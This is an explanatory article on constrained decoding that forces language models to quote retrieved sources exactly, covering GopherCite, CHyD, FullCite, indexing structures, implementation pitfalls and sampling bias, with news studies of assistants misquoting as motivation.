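# Restricting a language model to exact source sentences: how it works, what it guarantees and what it costs

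## Why models are made to quote their sources exactly

A language model that answers questions from a set of documents normally rephrases them. Some developers limit this by either restricting the model to sentences from the documents or letting it write freely but ensuring that any text marked as a quotation matches a document word for word. *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz et al., 2022) describes an early system of this kind, DeepMind's GopherCite, which supported its answers with verbatim quotations from documents found through Google Search. *Guaranteeing Faithful Evidence Extraction in Speculative Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Signé, Moreno et al., 2026) presents a newer method, Constrained Hybrid Decoding (CHyD), designed for fields such as aircraft maintenance, where answers must match certified documents exactly.

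### How a model writes, and why it can misquote

A language model produces text one token at a time. A token is a word or part of a word, and each model has a fixed vocabulary of them (GopherCite's had 32,000). At every step the model computes a score for each token in the vocabulary. A function called softmax then turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. If s(v) is the score of token v, its probability is

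p(v) = exp(s(v)) / Σ exp(s(u)),

where the sum runs over every token u in the vocabulary. The program draws one token from this distribution and adds it to the text, and the model computes a new set of scores for the longer text. This goes on until the model produces a token that means "end".

Without retrieval, a model has only the information that training left in its numerical weights. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), software searches a document collection or the web for passages relevant to the question and places them in the model's input along with the question. GopherCite, for instance, sent the user's question to Google Search and gave the model as much text from the resulting pages as would fit. The retrieved passages change the scores, making tokens that agree with them more likely.

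An invented example shows why that is not enough. A customer's warranty consists of three sentences:

- S1: "The warranty covers parts for two years."
- S2: "The warranty covers labour for one year."
- S3: "Neither period applies to commercial use."

The customer runs a café and asks whether the warranty covers the café's oven after 18 months. A search has found all three sentences, and they are in the model's input. Suppose the model has opened a quotation and written "The warranty covers labour for", and the next word in the source is "one". The model might give "one" a probability of 95%, "12" a probability of 3%, and other tokens the remaining 2%. The quotation would then depart from the source at this point one time in twenty. It may read "for 12 months" and still be in quotation marks.

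Softmax gives every token in the vocabulary a nonzero probability. Developers can exclude unlikely tokens, and Signé and colleagues did this in their experiments by sampling only from the most likely tokens that together made up 90% of the probability. But this cutoff is based on how likely a token is, regardless of whether it comes next in the source.

Longer quotations are also more likely to contain an error. If every token had a 99% chance of matching the source, a 40-token quotation would be exact about 67% of the time. At 99.9% per token, it would be exact about 96% of the time. Real probabilities vary a good deal between tokens, so these figures are only illustrative, but they help explain why a model can copy short phrases well and still make a mistake in a long sentence.

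Always taking the single most probable token would remove chance, but the model could still misquote because the most probable token can be wrong. When a source uses unusual wording, a more common phrase from the training data may score higher. Signé and colleagues consider technical fields especially prone to this error because training data contains little of their specialised vocabulary. Training a model to quote helps only partly. After such training, GopherCite's underlying model still got only about 75% of its quotations exactly right when its output was unconstrained.

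### Altered quotations in the news

Public broadcasters have done the largest studies of how often this happens in products that people use. In December 2024 the BBC asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity 100 questions about the news, and told them to use BBC articles where possible. The BBC usually blocks these assistants from its website, but it gave them access for the study. BBC journalists who knew each topic reviewed the answers, and the BBC published the results in February 2025 as *Representation of BBC News content in AI Assistants*.

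The reviewers found eight quotations that differed from the BBC article cited for them or did not appear in it. One came from a statement by the singer Liam Payne's family after his death. The family wrote that "Liam will forever live in our hearts" and called him "funny". Perplexity changed the first quotation to "will live forever in our hearts" and replaced "funny" with "loving". Both changes read naturally, so a reader without the original would have no reason to suspect them.

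The BBC's summary gives the error rate as 13% of quotations, and Nieman Lab repeated this. The figure is actually the eight faulty quotations divided by the 62 responses that contained BBC quotations. Since one response can contain several quotations, the true share of faulty quotations is at most 13% and probably lower.

The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, then ran a larger study, *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), with the BBC and 21 other organisations in 18 countries and 14 languages. In late May and early June 2025, these organisations collected answers from the free versions of the same four assistants. Their journalists rated 2,709 answers to a common set of questions. Of these, 1,053 contained direct quotations, and the journalists found significant problems with the quotations in 12% of them. Among the assistants the study singles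 out, Gemini had the worst record, with problems in 20% of 290 answers, and Copilot, which also quoted least, had the best, with problems in 4% of 190.

Some of the errors changed the meaning. In an answer about Türkiye and the European Union, Perplexity quoted its source as saying that membership criteria "remain unmet". The source, which was reporting the European Parliament, had said that the criteria "are not up for negotiation". In an answer about a strike by refuse collectors in Birmingham, Perplexity listed two statements under the heading "Key Quotes". One was a reworded remark by a union leader. The other was attributed to the city council, but the BBC could not find it anywhere.

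Neither study isolates the copying error described above, because the assistants ran their own web searches and the ratings do not separate answers that miscopied a page from answers produced without it. The EBU's reviewers also counted correct words attributed to the wrong person as errors. ChatGPT, for example, attributed a remark to President Zelensky that the cited article attributed to his economy minister. Forcing the model to copy exactly would not prevent that error. In the BBC study, one quotation was genuine but came from a different BBC article than those cited.

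The EBU's figures are also dated, because it tested ChatGPT with GPT-4o and Gemini with 2.5 Flash, and newer models have since overtaken both. Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) still cited the EBU's results in July 2026, alongside a survey in which 10% of respondents used AI chatbots for news. The EBU study had put that share at about 7% a year earlier.

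In February 2026, the same error got past professionals. The technology site Ars Technica retracted an article after the engineer Scott Shambaugh pointed out that he had never said the words it attributed to him. According to Harrison Dupré, in *Ars Technica Fires Reporter After AI Controversy Involving Fabricated Quotes*, the reporter had tried to "extract relevant verbatim source material" with an experimental AI tool. When the tool failed, he asked ChatGPT why and ended up with a paraphrase, which he mistook for Shambaugh's words. Ars Technica's *Editor's Note* (2026) says, "Direct quotations must always reflect what a source actually said."

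### Other fields where the wording counts

In journalism, a false quotation wrongs the person quoted. In other fields, the problem is often that the exact wording carries authority. Aircraft mechanics have to follow approved manuals, and Signé and colleagues point out that a paraphrase may invalidate compliance with the procedure. This applies even to a good paraphrase, because a torque limit or the order of two steps has authority from appearing in the certified document, and a mechanic cannot cite a model's summary instead.

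Exact wording also matters in contracts and legislation. One Gemini answer in the EBU study described a change in British law as making it illegal to buy disposable vapes. The law banned their sale and supply, so it applies to shopkeepers rather than their customers. In medicine, a summary can reverse the advice. The BBC found a Gemini answer with the claim that Britain's National Health Service recommends methods other than vaping to smokers who want to quit. The service does recommend vaping for that purpose, as an article cited elsewhere in the same answer made clear.

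Both of these were errors of paraphrase. With an exact sentence from the source beside each claim, readers could at least have noticed the error. For GopherCite, Menick and colleagues chose short quotations over links to whole web pages because a person can check a claim against a quotation faster.

### Three forms of answer

Based on these three sentences, the warranty fairly clearly does not cover the café owner's oven. Eighteen months is within the two-year period for parts and past the one-year period for labour, but S3 excludes commercial use from both. The form of a system's answers determines how much of this it can tell the owner.

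A **verbatim-only answer** consists entirely of source sentences:

> "The warranty covers parts for two years." "The warranty covers labour for one year." "Neither period applies to commercial use."

Because every word comes from the warranty, the answer cannot contain the word "no" or mention a café. The owner has to work out that running a café is commercial use. Signé and colleagues write that purely extractive methods lack the fluency and the ability to synthesize needed to answer questions across several sources.

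A **mixed answer** is free text with exact quotations marked inside it:

> No. A café is a business, and the warranty states that "Neither period applies to commercial use."

Here the model can draw the conclusion and address the owner's situation. The restriction applies only to the words between the marks, so it does not cover the inference from "café" to "commercial use". CHyD produces answers in this form, using square brackets as the marks.

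A **claim-and-quote answer** pairs each free statement with an exact quotation meant to support it:

> Claim: The warranty does not cover a café's oven after 18 months.
> Quotation: "Neither period applies to commercial use."

GopherCite used this form. Its answers followed a fixed template: first the claim, then the title of the document, then the quotation. Because the model writes from left to right, the order matters. Menick and colleagues express it as a product of two probabilities, with c standing for the retrieved passages:

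P(answer, evidence | question, c) = P(answer | question, c) × P(evidence | answer, question, c)

The first factor contains no evidence. The model writes a claim and then chooses a quotation to go with it, so it cannot use the quotation to correct the claim within the same answer. GopherCite partly made up for this by generating several answers to each question and showing the user the one that scored highest with a second model, trained on human preferences.

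### The decisions a builder has to make

The choice of answer form comes first because it determines how much text must be protected from alteration. A maintenance department may accept only the manual's own sentences. A help desk for kitchen appliances would probably lose customers if it answered only in those sentences, and would do better with a form that allows a plain "no".

A builder can enforce exact quotation in several ways. Constrained decoding limits the tokens a model may write next, which rules out a wrong word before it appears. Alternatively, the model can pick a sentence, for example by its number, and software can copy it. The model can also write the quotation freely, with software then comparing it with the retrieved passages and rejecting it if it differs. Each method can be used with any of the three forms of answer. An instruction in the prompt to quote exactly does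 not enforce anything, because it only changes how likely the model is to do so.

The builder also has to choose the unit of quotation. CHyD accepts any unbroken stretch of a retrieved passage, down to a single word. A test set on aeronautics and space compiled by Signé and colleagues includes the model answer "In the 1980s, radar was supplemented by [optronics]", with the quotation in brackets. That quotation is exact, but it supports very little by itself. Quoting whole sentences also gives the reader the subject and verb. Even then, the café owner can't tell from S3 alone which periods "neither period" refers to.

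Last, the builder needs a rule for questions that no sentence answers. The café owner might ask whether the warranty passes to the next owner of the oven, which none of the three sentences covers. A model that has to quote something will then quote something irrelevant. Signé and colleagues instructed their models to write "No answer" in such cases, which made up about a quarter of the questions in their aeronautics and space set. GopherCite declined to answer when its scoring model gave even the best candidate too low a score. When it declined up to a third of the questions, the share of good answers among the rest rose from 80% to 90% on one set of factual questions, and from 67% to 80% on a set that asked for explanations. The consumer assistants in the EBU study declined only 17 of 3,113 questions.

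## How the decoder is held to the source text

Constrained decoding changes the decoder, the program that picks tokens using a model's scores, and can leave the model unchanged. After the model scores the vocabulary, the decoder looks up which tokens would continue the source text and rules out all the others before picking one. Signé and colleagues applied the same procedure, CHyD, to three models from different developers without retraining any of them.

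### The procedure

CHyD has two modes. In ordinary mode the model can write any token. In quote mode it can only copy source text or stop copying.

1. Before the model starts writing, software splits the retrieved passages into tokens and builds an index of them.
2. The model writes freely until it produces the opening marker, "[". The decoder then switches to quote mode.
3. The decoder looks up every token that follows the text copied so far somewhere in the passages. At the start, when the model has copied nothing, this means every token in the passages.
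4. It sets the score of every other token to minus infinity, except for the closing marker, "]".
5. It applies softmax to the new scores and draws a token.
6. If the token is "]", the decoder returns to ordinary mode. Otherwise it adds the token to the copied text and goes back to step 3.

Signé and colleagues define the allowed tokens as a set. Let V be the vocabulary, C the retrieved passages and S the tokens copied since the quotation opened. Then

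F(S, C) = {v in V : S followed by v is an unbroken stretch of at least one passage in C}

The mask replaces each score s(v) with a new score s′(v):

s′(v) = s(v) if v is in F(S, C) or v is "]"

s′(v) = −∞ otherwise

Because exp(−∞) is zero, softmax gives every forbidden token a probability of exactly zero. The allowed tokens keep their proportions to each other and now add up to one:

p′(v) = p(v) / Σ p(u), where the sum runs over the allowed tokens u.

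The mask also blocks the end-of-answer token, so the model has to close a quotation before it can finish. If the copied text reaches the end of a passage, F is empty and the decoder has to write "]". After closing a quotation, the model can continue in its own words and later quote the same passage or a different one.

The lookup has to match everything in S. In the warranty, "for" is followed by "two" in S1 and by "one" in S2. A decoder that checked only the last word would therefore allow "The warranty covers labour for two years". Every pair of neighbouring words in that sentence occurs in the warranty, but the whole sentence does not, and it is false.

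### One step on the warranty

Suppose each word is one token and the model has opened a quotation and copied "The warranty covers". It now gives "everything" a probability of 0.5, "parts" 0.3, "labour" 0.1 and all other words 0.1 between them. In the warranty, only "parts" and "labour" follow these three words. Their probabilities add up to 0.4, so the decoder divides each by 0.4.

| Next word | Before the mask | After the mask |
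|---|---|---|
| everything | 0.5 | 0 |
| parts | 0.3 | 0.3 / 0.4 = 0.75 |
| labour | 0.1 | 0.1 / 0.4 = 0.25 |
| all others | 0.1 | 0 |

If the decoder draws "parts", the warranty leaves only one option at each later step, so the quotation must continue with "for two years" and the full stop. If it draws "labour", the quotation must continue with "for one year", and the model cannot write "12" instead of "one".

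This calculation assumes that the model can't stop mid-sentence, but CHyD allows "]" at every step. If "]" had all of the remaining 0.1, the probabilities would be 0.6 for "parts", 0.2 for "labour" and 0.2 for stopping, and one quotation in five would read "[The warranty covers]".

The model's most probable next word, "everything", would have led to a claim that the warranty doesn't make. The mask limits the model to two true sentences, but it doesn't help the model select the relevant one.

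### GopherCite's state machine

Menick and colleagues used the same kind of mask in GopherCite in 2022. Their decoder also enforced a template of claim, title and quotation, using a finite state machine, a program that moves between a fixed set of states when it detects certain signals. The signals were short combinations of punctuation that opened and closed each part of the answer.

| State | What the model may write |
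|---|---|
| Start | any token |
| Within the claim | any token |
| Claim ended | the marker that opens a title |
| Within the title | the exact title of a document in the model's input |
| Title ended | the marker that opens a quotation |
| Within the quotation | source text, or the marker that closes the quotation |
| Quotation ended | any token, including the start of a new claim |

A CHyD model can answer without quoting anything, whereas a GopherCite model had to name a document and give a quote after making a claim.

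The quote state accepted text from any document in the model's input, so the model could in principle give one document's title and then quote another. GopherCite avoided this during question answering by showing the model one document at a time.

The quote state also let the model begin a new stretch of source text. Some examples in GopherCite's prompts contain quotations that join two fragments with a bracketed ellipsis. Such a rule is risky because two exact fragments can form a false statement. Applied to the warranty, it would permit the false sentence "The warranty covers parts [...] for one year".

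Menick and colleagues needed the mask even to create their training data. They prompted the original model with a few examples of answers with quotations to generate more, but it had difficulty copying exactly, especially in longer quotations. They therefore masked its output, and human raters picked the good answers for training.

Later, during reinforcement learning, GopherCite's developers subtracted a penalty from the model's reward for wrong titles and for quotations that were malformed, missing, very short or inexact. They explain that the penalty was necessary despite the mask because their implementation was an incomplete prototype. GopherCite's design rules out misquotation, but its code evidently allowed some errors. The check for inexact quotations ignored capitalization.

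### FullCite's retries

*Explicit Evidence Grounding via Structured Inline Citation Generation* (Yeginbergen, Wührl and colleagues, 2026) describes FullCite, a more recent system with a similar structure. FullCite gives each claim a document identifier and a word-for-word snippet from that document. In the version with constrained decoding, the decoder tracks whether the model is writing a claim, an identifier or a snippet, and limits the next token accordingly. Snippets must be between 20 and 512 characters long.

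When the output breaks a rule, FullCite regenerates the whole answer. It retries up to three times, each time adding 0.5 to the temperature, a setting that makes less likely tokens more probable as it rises. The first attempt uses a temperature of 0.7, so the third retry uses 2.2. Raising the temperature can help the model avoid repeating its error, but it also makes the wording of the claims more erratic. If all the attempts fail, FullCite discards them and replies that it cannot answer from the documents provided.

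A strict token mask shouldn't need retries for wrong words, because it prevents the model from writing them. But an example from Yeginbergen and colleagues suggests that their decoder catches some errors only after the model has made them. The model wrote "responsive" instead of "responsible" in the phrase "culturally responsible learning environments affirm", which comes from a source about schools. They say the decoder would have rejected the output at that word and started again.

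CHyD's mask would have behaved differently, allowing "responsive" but blocking "affirm" three words later, because the same source also has a heading with the words "culturally responsive learning environments". The model would then have had to copy the text after the heading or close the quotation. FullCite's minimum length can prevent the model from closing the quotation, which may be one reason its decoder needs a way to start over.

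Restarting throws away correct claims and quotations along with the faulty one. With constrained decoding, FullCite refused 5% of the questions in a biomedical test set, 18% in a set written by experts in 32 fields and 57% in a set of ambiguous general-knowledge questions. When Yeginbergen and colleagues asked for exact quotations in the prompt instead of constraining the decoder, the refusal rate was at most 0.2%. But that version had no check that could reject an answer, so some of the extra answers had bad quotations. Yeginbergen and colleagues also suspect that some of the general-knowledge documents don't state the answer explicitly enough to quote.

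### Finding the allowed tokens

The decoder has to look up the allowed tokens at every step of every quotation. With a few short passages, it could search the text each time. Of the test sets Signé and colleagues used, the one with the longest passages averaged 831 tokens of source text per question, which a computer can scan quickly. An index avoids the repeated scanning and becomes necessary when the model may quote from a large collection. The type of index also affects where a quotation can begin.

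A **prefix tree** stores whole sentences as branching paths. S1 and S2 share the path "The warranty covers" and then split at "parts" and "labour", while S3 has its own path. The decoder tracks its position in the tree and allows only the tokens that branch from it. If each word and full stop is one token, the three sentences have 23 tokens, but the tree stores 20 because S1 and S2 share three. Memory grows with the length of the text, but the time it takes to follow a branch doesn't depend on the number of sentences. A prefix tree would also suit GopherCite's title state, where the model has to copy one complete item from a short list.

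With a prefix tree, the model can only begin a quotation at the start of a sentence. To let it begin anywhere, the tree would have to store each sentence again from its second token, its third and so on. The tree would then store 100 tokens instead of 23 for the warranty, and about 346,000 for an 831-token passage.

A **suffix tree** solves this problem by storing each stretch without branches as a single link to the source text. A related structure, the **suffix automaton**, merges places that have the same continuations. Both grow in proportion to the length of the text, and both let the decoder continue from its current place without searching again. CHyD builds a suffix tree from the retrieved passages while answering the question.

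Even so, these structures can be much larger than the text. *Infini-gram mini* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that an earlier project's suffix automaton took up 29 times as much storage as the text it covered. At that ratio, an 831-token passage of about 3.3 kilobytes would need an index of less than 100 kilobytes, so the size hardly matters for one question. An index of 13.4 gigabytes of Wikipedia text would take up about 390 gigabytes.

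Bevilacqua, Ottaviano and colleagues (2022), in *Autoregressive Search Engines*, indexed that amount of Wikipedia text in only 8.8 gigabytes. They used an **FM-index**, a compressed index that can also reconstruct the text, so the system doesn't have to store a separate copy. Its basic idea is visible in the string CABAC. Add an end sign, #, write out every rotation of the string and sort them alphabetically:

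```
1  #CABAC
2  ABAC#C
3  AC#CAB
4  BAC#CA
5  C#CABA
6  CABAC#
```

The index keeps only the first and last columns, in compressed form. Because each row wraps around, its last letter comes just before its first letter in the original string. To find "AC", the program starts with the rows that begin with C, which are rows 5 and 6. Their last letters are A and #, so one of the two Cs has an A before it.

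That A is the second one in the last column. Copies of the same letter appear in the same order in both columns, so it is also the second A in the first column, in row 3. Row 3 ends in B, which means a B comes before "AC". The program can repeat this for a phrase of any length.

Because this search runs backwards and a language model writes forwards, a builder can index the text in reverse, so that the letter or token before a match in the index is the next one to write. Bevilacqua and colleagues give the time for listing all possible next tokens as proportional to |V| log |V|, where |V| is the vocabulary size. With GopherCite's vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, that is on the order of half a million operations per step, regardless of the collection's size.

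| Index | What the model can quote | Memory | Time per lookup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefix tree of sentences | whole sentences, or their openings if it may stop early | proportional to the text | independent of the number of sentences |
| Suffix tree or automaton | any span | proportional to the text, but many times its size | independent of the length of the text |
| FM-index | any span | proportional to the text, and usually smaller than it | depends on the vocabulary, not on the length of the text |

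An index of a whole collection can replace the separate search for passages. *From RAG to RICHES* (Jain, Baldini Soares and Kwiatkowski, 2024) describes a system in which the model alternates between its own words and text copied from anywhere in a Wikipedia-based collection. The model finds a document by starting to quote from it.

The FM-index works efficiently only for the full collection, which is a drawback when only some of the documents are relevant. This happens in *1-PAGER* (2023), an earlier system of this type, where each phrase the model writes narrows the set of documents. A company whose staff are allowed to see different documents would have the same problem, because with one shared index every user could get continuations from all of them.

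The index also has to be in fast memory. Xu and colleagues kept theirs on disk to cover 46 terabytes of web text, and a search for a short phrase took up to 0.4 seconds. At that speed, one search per token could add 16 seconds to a 40-token quotation.

### Whole sentences or any span

CHyD works with tokens, so its quotations can begin or end inside a word. If the tokeniser splits "labour" into the tokens "lab" and "our", CHyD's formula permits "[The warranty covers lab]".

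To restrict the model to whole sentences, a builder must let it begin a quotation only with the first token of a sentence and write "]" only at the end of one. A prefix tree with marked sentence endings enforces both rules and prevents dead ends, since every path leads to the end of a sentence. The model then has three possible quotations from the warranty, compared with 100, counting repeats, if it can quote any span within a sentence.

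LLGuidance, an open-source library for constrained decoding, has a ready-made rule for this. The builder supplies a list of chunks, which can be sentences, words or single characters, and the model may write any run of consecutive chunks. With the warranty's sentences as chunks, the model could quote S1 and S2 together but would need separate quotations for S1 and S3.

The rule accepts an empty quotation and joins the chunks without adding spaces, either of which could surprise a developer. If the chunks don't include the spaces between sentences, the output will read "two years.The warranty".

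Restricting output to whole sentences also depends on splitting the source text correctly. A program that ends a sentence at every full stop would split "Fit a No. 4 bolt" after "No.", and the mask would then treat each fragment as a sentence. Tables and parts lists, which are common in maintenance manuals, may contain no sentences.

Jain and colleagues point out that a sentence may also be unclear without its neighbours. One of their alternatives is to index propositions, short statements that each make sense alone. For example, "He has 7M followers on Twitter" becomes "Tom Cruise has 7M followers on Twitter". This would help clarify "neither period" in S3. But a language model wrote the propositions in their index, so copying one exactly reproduces a paraphrase, which is unsuitable for a contract or a certified manual, where the source's exact wording is needed.

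### Common implementation errors

Many tokenisers attach a space to the word that follows it, so "The" at the start of a passage and "The" in the middle are different tokens. Suppose the passage contains S1, S2 and S3 in that order, and the model writes "The" directly after the opening bracket. This token has no space, so it matches the beginning of S1 but not of S2. Three words later, the mask allows "parts" and forbids "labour" only because the first token had no space. The quotation will be exact, but the decoder, rather than the model, will have determined which sentence is quoted.

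Comparing characters instead of tokens is more reliable. The decoder allows any token whose characters continue the source text, so the model can write "labour" as one token or two. Xu and colleagues similarly index the text's bytes to make their search more flexible.

The markers can also merge with other characters. Signé and colleagues found that a model sometimes produced "[S" as a single token when their decoder was checking for "[". The decoder then stayed in ordinary mode, so the model wrote the quotation without being restricted to the source text. They attribute CHyD's few remaining misquotations to cases like this. Their decoder does accept "]." and "]," as well as "]" at the end of a quotation. To prevent the error at the opening, a builder could forbid every token that combines "[" with other characters. Signé and colleagues suggest adding special control tokens to the vocabulary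 and training the model to use them.

Special tokens would also help when the source contains the marker. The school document in FullCite's example includes the words "[The teachers]". If a CHyD model copied that passage, the closing bracket would end quote mode, and the model could continue freely while appearing to quote. In ordinary mode, a footnote number in square brackets would turn quote mode on by accident. Quotation marks are worse markers because they are so common in news articles.

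Correct tokens don't always produce the correct characters. Signé and colleagues also tested a small model that selects a span by its first and last tokens, and its output didn't always match the source because converting the tokens back to text had changed some spaces and punctuation. A builder can avoid this by recording each quotation's position and displaying the original characters from there. Cleaning the source text before indexing can also cause mismatches. If a program has replaced curly quotation marks or removed hyphens at line breaks, the model will copy the cleaned text exactly, but the quotation may differ from the published document.

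If the index treats several documents as one long text, a quotation can start at the end of one and continue into the next. CHyD's formula prevents this by requiring the whole span to come from a single passage. Bevilacqua and colleagues put a separator token between documents, and Xu and colleagues use a byte that never occurs in ordinary text. The mask then has to forbid the separator inside quotations. Some phrases copied by Bevilacqua and colleagues' system include the separator between a page's title and its text, which would be an error in a quotation but is harmless there because the system uses the phrases only to find documents.

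Passages that break off mid-sentence cause a similar problem, because the decoder has to close the quotation where the passage ends. When Menick and colleagues shortened documents to fit GopherCite's input, they began each excerpt at the start of a sentence. Excerpts also need to stop at the end of a sentence.

CHyD also stops generating when it reaches a maximum length, which was only 64 tokens in some of Signé and colleagues' tests. This can leave a quotation without a closing marker, which the software that displays the answer has to handle.

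The decoder has to apply the mask before any cutoff that removes unlikely tokens. If it first kept only the most likely tokens that make up 50% of the probability, only "everything" would be left after "The warranty covers". The mask would then remove that token, leaving the decoder no token to choose.

### Access to the model and software support

Using a token mask requires changing the model's scores at every step. Builders can do this with a model that runs on their own computers. With a model that a company offers over the internet, they can use a mask only if the company applies it or lets customers supply one.

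Programs for running models on a server usually call the component that changes scores a logits processor, after "logits", the technical term for the raw scores. According to *Custom Logits Processors*, users of vLLM, a widely used open-source program of this kind, can write their own processor and load it at start-up without changing vLLM's code. The documentation warns that the interface may still change. One of vLLM's example scripts already forbids every token except a chosen one, and a quotation mask would instead permit every token in the allowed set.

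According to vLLM's *Logits Processors*, a vLLM processor works on a whole batch of requests at once. It receives a table of scores with one row per request and one column per vocabulary token. Each request has its own retrieved passages, so the processor needs a separate index and record of the copied text for each row. If it mixed up two rows, one user's answer could quote another user's documents.

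NVIDIA's *Logits Processing* describes an interface in the company's model-serving software, Dynamo, that isn't tied to one inference engine. It lists adapters for vLLM, SGLang and NVIDIA's own TensorRT-LLM, so in principle a builder can write the mask once and use it with all three.

With LLGuidance, the builder doesn't have to write the mask. Its grammars can allow free text up to a trigger, then a constrained part, then free text again, as a mixed answer requires. They can also require at least one constrained part, so that the model can't answer without a quotation. llama.cpp, a program that runs models on ordinary computers, supports LLGuidance. XGrammar, another constrained-decoding library, accepts a compatible grammar language, according to XGrammar's *Lark Grammar*. A builder should still test whether the rule for chunks works there.

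The way a library prepares its masks matters more for quotations than for most other uses, because the retrieved passages change with every question. According to a description of LLGuidance reprinted in IBM's *llguidance-1.7.5 metadata and description*, the Outlines library calculates the masks for every possible state in advance, while LLGuidance calculates each mask when the decoder needs it. Calculating them in advance makes sense for a fixed format, which thousands of requests can share. For quotations, Outlines would have to repeat the preparation for every question.

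## Choosing the right sentence, and starting and stopping a quotation

A token mask prevents copying errors, but the model can still choose the wrong sentence, or start or stop a quotation in the wrong place. It makes much of the choice of sentence with the first word, before it has evaluated any complete sentence.

### Why the first word decides too much

Suppose the café owner's model has opened a quotation and can copy only one whole sentence from the warranty. It gives "The" a probability of 0.6 as the first word and "Neither" 0.1. After "The", the rest of S1 has a probability of 0.02 and the rest of S2 0.01, because the model would mostly go on to write something that isn't in the warranty, such as "The oven is not covered". After "Neither", the rest of S3 has a probability of 0.5.

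| Sentence | First word | Rest | Whole sentence | Share when weighing whole sentences | Share when masking token by token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S1 (parts) | 0.6 | 0.02 | 0.012 | 18% | 57% |
| S2 (labour) | 0.6 | 0.01 | 0.006 | 9% | 29% |
| S3 (commercial use) | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 74% | 14% |

Each whole sentence's weight is its probability divided by the total for all three, 0.068. This is the share it would have if the model wrote freely many times and software kept only the outputs that matched a warranty sentence. S3, which answers the café owner's question, gets about three quarters.

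A mask applied token by token gives a very different result. At the first step it allows only "The" and "Neither", so "The" gets 0.6 / 0.7, or 86%. The mask then forces "warranty" and "covers", however low their probability under the model. If the model gives "parts" twice the probability of "labour" and the mask forces every later token, S1 ends up with 57% and S2 with 29%. A decoder that always takes the most probable allowed token would quote S1 every time.

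The general formula shows where the information goes. If P(w) is the model's own probability for a sentence w, and Z₁, Z₂ and so on are the total probabilities of the allowed tokens at each step, the masked decoder produces w with probability

q(w) = P(w) / (Z₁ × Z₂ × … × Zₙ)

For S3 this is 0.05 / (0.7 × 0.5), or 14%. For S1 it is 0.012 / (0.7 × 0.03), or 57%. The 0.03 is the chance that a quotation beginning with "The" would be a warranty sentence. Such a low chance is strong evidence against starting with "The", but dividing by it removes that evidence.

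The bias can also favour rare openings. *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals* (2026) gives an example with three binary digits, exactly one of which must be 1. If the model assigns 0 and 1 equal probability at each position, 001, 010 and 100 should each have a probability of one third. With a mask, 100 gets one half, because the first digit is still equally likely to be 0 or 1, although two valid strings start with 0 and only one starts with 1. In a more extreme example from *The Parser Already Knows* (2026), one of 17 equally likely strings gets half the probability because it is the only one that starts with 0.

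The size of the effect depends on how well the model copies without a mask. If the model would finish copying a source sentence almost regardless of which first word it chose, the totals at later steps are all close to one and the mask changes little. GopherCite's trained model copied about three quarters of its quotations exactly without a mask, so the warranty figures probably exaggerate the problem for a model trained that way. The problem should be worse for a model that tends to paraphrase, which is also the kind that most needs a mask.

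CHyD lets the model close the quotation at any point, so it can abandon one it started badly. But this leaves a fragment such as "[The warranty]", and the model then has to open a second quotation to reach S3.

### Scoring whole sentences and beam search

With only a few retrieved passages, a builder can avoid the distortion by scoring every sentence in full. The model processes each candidate as if it had just written it, and software multiplies the token probabilities. This is faster than generating the sentences because the model already has the text and can process all the tokens in parallel. Scoring 831 tokens of source text adds roughly as much work as reading the passages a second time. The builder has to repeat the scoring for every quotation because the preceding text changes the scores.

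If quotations can start and end anywhere, the computation required rises steeply, because the model has to process the passage from every possible starting position to the end.

Full scoring also favours short sentences. A 40-token sentence whose tokens each have a probability of 0.9 scores 0.015, while a 10-token sentence at 0.8 per token scores 0.107. A builder can correct for this by averaging over the tokens, but the result is no longer the model's own distribution. In either case, the score measures how likely the model is to write a sentence, which is only a rough guide to whether the sentence answers the question.

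Beam search is a compromise that takes less computation. The decoder keeps a fixed number of partial texts, extends all of them and retains the most probable. With a beam of two, it would keep both "The" and "Neither" after the first step. If the model assigns "warranty" a low probability after "The", the probability of that path soon drops below that of S3, and the decoder selects S3.

But the decoder can still lose S3 if the drop comes late. Suppose "The warranty covers parts" still has a probability of 0.4 and "The warranty covers labour" 0.2. These two fill the beam, so the decoder discards S3, whose opening never had a probability above 0.1, and can't recover it when the other two become unlikely a few words later. A beam of three would keep S3 here because there are only three sentences.

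The decoder also has to rank partial texts by the model's original probabilities. If it instead uses the probabilities after masking, which are rescaled to add up to one at each step, S1 has 57% and S3 has 14%, so even an unlimited beam selects S1.

### Correcting the distortion by sampling

Some applications need a random sample from the correct distribution rather than the single best output. Park, Wang and colleagues (2024) showed in *Grammar-Aligned Decoding* that masking distorts this distribution, and they set out the problem of correcting it. Their work concerns formal grammars, such as the rules of a programming language, but the same mathematics applies to source sentences. *AdapTrack* (2025) states the goal that any two valid outputs should keep the relative probabilities the model gave them. The model gives S3 about four times the probability of S1, but masking makes S1 four times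 as likely as S3.

The correction multiplies each token's probability by the chance that the text will turn out valid if the model continues freely from there. In the warranty, that chance is 0.03 after "The" and 0.5 after "Neither". The corrected weights are 0.6 × 0.03 = 0.018 for "The" and 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05 for "Neither", so "Neither" correctly gets 74% at the first step.

Most grammars allow too many possible continuations for the decoder to calculate this chance, and *GrammarRL* (2026) calls the exact calculation generally impractical. Quoting whole sentences from a few passages is an exception because the list of valid outputs is short. Researchers have tried several approximations for the other grammars.

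**Rejection sampling** lets the model write freely and discards invalid outputs. The remaining outputs follow the model's own distribution over valid outputs exactly, but the model would need about 15 attempts on average to produce one warranty sentence. In *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy*, Anaya Gonzalez, Vaidya and colleagues (2025) asked Llama-3.1-8B for test files for a database program, and only 2 of 500 outputs satisfied their grammar.

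**ASAp**, the method of Park and colleagues, records failed attempts and subtracts their probability from later ones. After enough failures beginning with "The", it would start with "Neither" more often. In their tests on code and language tasks, ASAp's outputs often had a higher probability under the model than those from plain masking. But *Approximately Aligned Decoding* (2024) points out that ASAp must encounter each error before it can exclude it, and that the number of possible errors grows exponentially with length. On the database problem, 100 samples from ASAp were still further from the correct distribution than those from plain masking.

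**Markov chain Monte Carlo**, which Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues used instead, starts with a masked output and repeatedly proposes a replacement. In its simplest version, the proposal is a new masked output. The program replaces the current output x with the proposal y with probability

min(1, P(y) × q(x) / (P(x) × q(y)))

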